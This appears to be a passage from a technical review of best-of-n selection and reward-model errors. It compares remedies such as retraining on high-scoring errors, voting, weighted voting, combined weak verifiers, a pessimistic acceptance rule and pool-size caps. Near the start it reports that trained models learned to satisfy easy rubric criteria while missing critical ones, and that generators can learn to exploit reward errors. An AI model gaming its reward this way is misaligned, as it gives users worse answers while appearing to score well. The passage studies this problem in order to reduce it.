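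*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of trade-off in training. Models learned to meet easy criteria while missing critical ones, and their responses were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged on criteria from physicians that were not used in training. Grouping the criteria into sets that a response must satisfy together improved appropriateness without reducing coverage of the listed content. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that the quality of rubric-trained models' responses to unfamiliar prompts rises and then falls, as earlier work had found with learned reward models.

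### Why the training results may not carry over to best-of-n

The theorem describes the final solution of an optimisation problem, which real training may never reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse the path of training in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. They prove that wrong scores on responses the generator rarely writes at first have a negligible effect, because a response's influence on each update is proportional to its probability. The guarantee weakens exponentially with training time, so a generator trained for a long time can still learn to exploit such errors.

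Best-of-n lacks this protection because a large pool will probably contain even rare errors. A list of criteria that works well in reinforcement learning could therefore still fail with best-of-n.

Shang and colleagues found some practical support for concentrating on high scores. They used 13 reward models to train each of four language models, then tested which measure of accuracy best predicted the improvement. A measure that ignored ranking errors when the worse responses scored below the generator's average usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement was still below 0.4.

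These lists are also less practical for best-of-n than for training, because each list applies to one prompt and the best ones required several strong models to answer that prompt first. During training, the developer can collect those answers once and reuse the list many times. To make such a list for a new question from a user, the developer would have to collect the strong models' answers first, and could then return one of them. A list written from the question alone doesn't need those answers, but that was the weakest version in the experiments.

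### Millions of pairs from other models

An ordinary reward model doesn't need a new list of criteria for each question, and much larger training sets may let it learn from other models' responses after all. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their 5,000 Gemini pairs as a medium-sized set. They argue criteria are most useful in specialised fields such as medicine, where large training sets are hard to find.

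For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight reward models on 26 million pairs selected from more than 40 public sources. The models have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. Performance kept improving with pool size for every model on all five best-of-n tasks, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA. In the earlier experiments with large pools, Skywork models gave more mixed results.

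The 8-billion-parameter Llama version also worked well as a training reward. Training with it raised the average score on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9 for a fine-tuned Llama model and from 40.0 to 52.3 for a fine-tuned Qwen model. The millions of pairs used to train the reward model did not have to come from either of these models.

Size alone doesn't explain the success. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the team's small initial set brought no improvement. But about 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

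Human judgement accounted for much of the improvement. In a small test, filtering the pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds of selection, the version without human guidance levelled off at about 74 to 75, compared with 83 for the full method. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, which language models then used as examples when labelling others.

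The Gemini pairs in *Chasing the Tail* were far fewer than the Skywork pairs and, unlike them, came from one model, covered only medical prompts, and were labelled by GPT-4.1 without human checks. Their poor result is evidence against training on a small set of that kind. Even 290,000 pairs is 58 times as many as the Gemini set, so a developer in a specialised field may find it cheaper to write criteria than to collect enough reliably labelled pairs.

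## Retraining on high-scoring errors and relying less on the top score

If a verifier ranks wrong solutions first in large pools, the developer can train it on those solutions or change the selection rule so that a single misjudged candidate matters less. Retraining requires new labels. Most such rules need no new training, but several work only when different solutions can share the same final answer.

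### Labelling the top of large pools

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare errors. In the earlier worked example, 0.1% of samples are wrong solutions that outscore everything else, so a developer who labels 10,000 random samples would find about ten of them. If the developer instead draws 3,200 solutions to each of 1,000 training problems and labels only the ten highest-scoring solutions for each problem, the same number of labels will turn up about 3,200 high-scoring errors. The developer then adds them to the original training set and retrains the verifier.

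One round of retraining may only expose the next kind of error. Suppose another kind makes up 0.01% of samples and ranks just below the first kind but above the correct solutions. If retraining removes only the first kind, accuracy with 3,200 candidates rises from 4.1% to 72.6%, and the rarer errors cause the remaining failures. Labelling ten candidates per problem would have found about 320 of the rarer errors, while labelling only the winner would have found about 11. But retraining also changes other solutions' scores, so a wrong solution that used to score moderately may now rank first, and the old labels don't cover it. The developer therefore has to draw new pools, rank them with the new verifier and label the top candidates again.

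Faulty answer keys matter more with each round, as the number of real errors falls. If 1.7% of the 1,000 problems have a wrong answer in the key, up to 170 of the labelled solutions could be correct ones marked wrong. Those 170 would be about 5% of the solutions labelled wrong in a round with 3,200 real errors, but about a third in a round with only 320.

Lightman and colleagues chose their process verifier's training solutions in much this way, and its results kept improving as the pool grew to 1,860 samples. The human step labels may also have contributed.

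Some researchers construct convincing errors instead of searching for them. *StructReward* (2026) describes having a stronger model rewrite exactly one step in each of a model's correct solutions. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) makes small edits to top-scoring candidates to build a test for reward models. This takes less compute than drawing thousands of samples, but a verifier might learn to recognise the edits instead of the errors. Something similar happened in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), where a model wrote the rejected captions in some training pairs. The reward model learned to distinguish human-written captions from model-written ones, which made it worse than useless on a benchmark where models had written both responses.

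### Training over several rounds with an improving generator

Hosseini and colleagues collected training data in rounds for V-STaR, but they improved the generator between rounds instead of searching for high-scoring errors. In each of three rounds, they sampled 16 solutions per problem, then added the correct ones to the generator's training data and all 16 to the verifier's. A better generator should make subtler mistakes, so the incorrect solutions in the verifier's training data should become harder to detect.

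With Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, best-of-64 accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher on mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher on programming than with earlier methods. Those methods either improved the generator without a verifier or trained a verifier on one generator's solutions. Three rounds beat a single round with the same total of 48 solutions per problem. On a set of short Python tasks, later rounds of the verifier helped more than later rounds of the generator, but a fourth round added only 0.3%.

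This is good evidence for collecting data in rounds, but it doesn't show that doing so improves ranking in very large pools. Accuracy levelled off at about 16 candidates. On grade-school mathematics, where the researchers drew 1,000 solutions per problem, V-STaR's lead over majority voting began to shrink slightly beyond 64 candidates. The training method also mattered a great deal. An ordinary outcome verifier trained on the same solutions as the single-round version stopped gaining after four candidates.

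Hosseini and colleagues tried using verifier scores to choose training solutions. They drew 64 solutions per problem, kept the eight correct ones with the highest scores, and added an equal number of wrong ones. This brought no substantial gain. However, they used the scores to pick correct solutions, so the experiment doesn't test training on high-scoring errors.

### Using a reward model to find its own mistakes

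Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to steer language models toward responses that the reward model will misjudge. They start with one model that writes the kind of response people preferred and another, trained on reversed preferences, that writes bad ones. At each step, they choose from the five most likely next tokens, steering the good model toward low scores and the bad model toward high scores while still favouring likely tokens. They keep a response if its score reverses the order of the original training pair.

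They applied this to the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. For BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful requests, the training set grew from 73,907 pairs to 81,297. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model ranked ordinary test pairs correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|
| Original pairs | 68.75% |
| Original pairs and failures, trained from scratch | 67.01% |
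| Original model fine-tuned on failures alone | 51.51% |
| The same, with a penalty for changing the model's internal representations | 52.32% |

With 512 test pairs, the first drop could be due to chance. But fine-tuning on the failures alone left the reward model hardly better than guessing, so developers who label the top-scoring samples from large pools should keep ordinary samples in the training set too.

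The model trained from scratch on both sets was less affected, on average, by padding, repetition and misspellings, though it did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Pathmanathan and Huang tested best-of-n only with pools of 16, and the selected responses were about as good as before or slightly better.

The method may help less in large pools. Bad responses with high scores harm best-of-n most, and the method was not clearly better at finding these than random edits or edits by a prompted language model. Its advantage was in finding good responses with low scores. The steering also produces text that a generator would rarely write. One refusal to help with a cyberattack, full of misspellings and stray capitals, scored −1.21, while a reply that complied scored 2.08. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the method finds every kind of failure.

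### Letting the top candidates vote

A developer can also leave the verifier as it is and stop automatically returning the top-scoring solution. Cobbe and colleagues chose the final answer by a vote among the highest-scoring solutions. Voting worked best among the top three to five when they sampled 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 when they sampled 3,200.

The worked example shows why more voters help. A pool of 3,200 contains about three high-scoring errors on average. Best-of-n selects one of them, but about 27 of the top 30 candidates are correct. The table gives the vote's accuracy in the worst case, where all the high-scoring errors reach the same wrong answer.

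| Solutions that vote | Pool of 100 | Pool of 3,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 17.1% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 38.0% |
| 9 | nearly 100% | 78.1% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Voting works this well only because the errors are spread evenly over the problems. In the uneven version of the example, one problem in ten has a 1% rate of high-scoring errors and the others have none. On that problem, a pool of 3,200 contains about 32 errors, enough to fill all 30 places in the vote. The vote is right on 90% of problems, the same as best-of-n. A correct answer that appears only three times in the pool can also lose if many of the other 27 samples in the vote share a wrong answer.

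Majority voting is least useful when the generator keeps making the same mistake. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 500 hard questions about images 16 times each, and on average 85% of its answers to a question agreed. Every separate scoring model chose answers better than a majority vote over all 16 did.

### Adding up scores by final answer

Weighted best-of-n, which Snell and colleagues used, lets the whole pool take part by choosing the final answer with the highest total score:

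$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of candidate i and $r_i$ is its score. In a very large pool, an answer's total score is proportional to how often the generator gives it, multiplied by its average score. The choice therefore depends on average scores, which ordinary training improves, and hardly at all on a few extreme scores. If 5% of samples give the correct answer and score 0.9 on average, that answer beats a wrong one that makes up 40% of samples and averages 0.1, because 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 is more than 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04.

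The same arithmetic works against rare correct answers. If one sample in 1,000 is correct and scores 0.9, a wrong answer that makes up 30% of samples must average less than 0.003 to lose, and few verifiers give scores that low so consistently.

There is little evidence that the weighting itself helps. Hosseini and colleagues tried weighted voting and weighted reranking with V-STaR and saw no gain.

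Neither kind of vote works for proofs, essays or long programs, because thousands of attempts may all differ. When they do, each candidate gets one vote, and weighted best-of-n returns the same candidate as ordinary best-of-n. A developer can sometimes group short programs by their outputs on the same inputs, but proofs have no outputs to compare.

### Combining verifiers whose errors differ

Other verifiers can give a second opinion on a candidate even when no other candidate shares its answer. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combines up to 33 reward models and prompted language models. It converts each verifier's scores to pass or fail and drops verifiers that give almost every candidate the same verdict. If a verifier passes a fraction t of correct candidates and a fraction f of wrong ones, a pass multiplies the odds that the candidate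 is correct by t/f, and a fail multiplies them by (1 − t)/(1 − f).

Weaver estimates t and f with very few labels. It assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, so two verifiers agree more often than chance only because both detect correctness. It then calculates their accuracy from how often each pair agrees and the overall share of correct candidates. It estimates that share from labels on about 1% of the questions, taken from the test set itself.

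The researchers drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Best single reward model on a public ranking | 72.7% |
| Plain average of the top ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage | 91.9% |

The plain average did worse than the best single reward model, so the weighting and filtering matter. In a separate comparison, keeping every verifier gave 79.4%, while dropping those that passed or failed nearly every answer gave 85.2%. The paper also tested pools of up to 1,024 answers and found that Weaver kept closing the gap to coverage. Weaver had trouble picking out the correct answers on a set of olympiad problems that had very few of them.

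Whether this carries over to larger pools depends on how often a wrong candidate passes all the verifiers. If ten verifiers each pass 80% of correct candidates and 40% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, then 10.7% of correct candidates pass all ten, but only about one wrong candidate in 9,500 does. The slope at the origin is then 1,024, and on a problem that the generator solves 20% of the time, accuracy approaches 99.6%.

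If 1% of wrong candidates contain a mistake that none of the ten verifiers can detect, and so pass all ten, the slope drops to about 11 and accuracy approaches only 73%. Adding ten more verifiers that also miss these mistakes lowers the limit to 22%, because the candidates that contain them always get 20 passes and correct candidates rarely do.

The blind spot would barely change the usual measures of independence, raising the correlation between two of these verifiers' verdicts only from 0.10 to 0.11. The average correlation between Weaver's verifiers was about 0.03, but that figure covers all candidates, so we can infer little from it about the few that nearly every verifier passes. The Weaver paper attributes the shrinking benefit of extra verifiers to shared biases on hard questions. Iyengar's judges also often accepted the same wrong answers. Such errors could distort Weaver's weights,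 because verifiers with a common bias agree more often and Weaver would count that agreement as accuracy.

A developer can check directly for a shared blind spot by labelling candidates that every verifier passes. If the errors of the ten verifiers above were independent, about one of 9,500 wrong candidates would pass all ten, so finding about 95 would reveal the blind spot.

### A rule that limits the pull of high scores

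In best-of-n, a larger pool gives a better chance of finding a good response, but it also makes selection more extreme. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a rule that they call inference-time pessimism. The developer chooses a parameter β, and the rule gives each candidate y with score r(y) the weight

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where the software sets the cutoff λ so that the average weight in the pool is 1. It then goes through a fresh set of samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns one more random sample. A candidate with a slightly higher score has only a slightly better chance, whereas in best-of-n it wins outright.

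In the worked example, suppose the high-scoring errors score 1, correct solutions 0.9 and all other wrong solutions 0.01. The table shows the result the rule approaches as the pool grows.

| β | Accuracy | Average number of samples before one is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.3 |
| 0.001 | 89.7% | 103 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 1,000 |

Once the pool is large enough, accuracy still depends on β but no longer on n. It also depends on the values of the scores, not just their order. If correct solutions scored 0.5 instead of 0.9, accuracy at β = 0.001 would fall from 90% to 50%.

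The guarantee compares the rule with any other way of writing responses. For a comparison model that writes only correct solutions, let C be one divided by the generator's success rate. If the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary samples is ε², the loss in true reward is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

This bound doesn't depend on the pool size, whereas the earlier bound for best-of-n grows with $\sqrt{n}$. With β set to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, the loss is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which Huang and colleagues prove is the best any method can guarantee. Best-of-n can't match this guarantee in general, even with the ideal pool size.

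This is a floor, so the rule's accuracy can still fall toward it from a higher starting point. The floor is also low when correct answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is correct, C is 1,000, so the first term alone is at least 1 unless the mean squared error is below 0.001. The best β depends on C and ε, which vary from problem to problem and are usually unknown to the developer. In tests on GSM8K with an OpenAssistant reward model, as n grew, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while the rule's accuracy hardly declined.

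### Capping the pool

The simplest remedy is to measure best-of-n accuracy at several pool sizes on held-out problems and use the size that works best. In the worked example, the best size is 16, with 98.1% accuracy. Capping the pool size this way works for proofs and essays as long as someone can judge the selected responses. The developer also doesn't need to forecast accuracy, because they measure it at the size the system will use. With the formula of Hosseini and colleagues, they can estimate accuracy at all the smaller sizes from one large pool per problem.

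But developers have to use the same cap for every problem. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer may not be able to tell where the decline begins, especially for a single prompt. The next table compares the selection rules on the two versions of the worked example and on problems that the generator solves once in 1,000 tries, where the verifier always ranks a correct solution first. It uses the same scores as before and assumes that wrong solutions of each kind share one answer. The rows for the pessimistic rule show the accuracy that the rule approaches in a large pool.

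| Selection rule | Errors spread evenly | Errors on one problem in ten | Correct once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3,200 | 4.1% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 98.1% | 98.2% | 1.6% |
| Vote among the top 30 of 3,200 | nearly 100% | 90.0% | nearly 0% |
| Weighted best-of-3,200 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.0005 | 79.7% | 90.0% | 100% |

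On the easier problems, a cap of 16 samples does almost as well as any other rule and needs far fewer samples than the rules that use 3,200. On the hard problems, it loses nearly all the benefit of a large pool, as do most of the other rules. The pessimistic rule with a small β is the best compromise here, but only because the errors score just slightly above the correct solutions. With other scores, the rules could rank differently. None of these studies compared all the rules on the same large pools.

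Retraining could raise best-of-n accuracy in the first two columns by moving the high-scoring errors below the correct solutions. It can't raise accuracy in the third, where best-of-n fails only when the pool contains no correct solution. Retraining also changes the best cap on pool size, though perhaps not by much. If it made the high-scoring errors in the worked example ten times rarer, the best pool size would rise only from 16 to 23.
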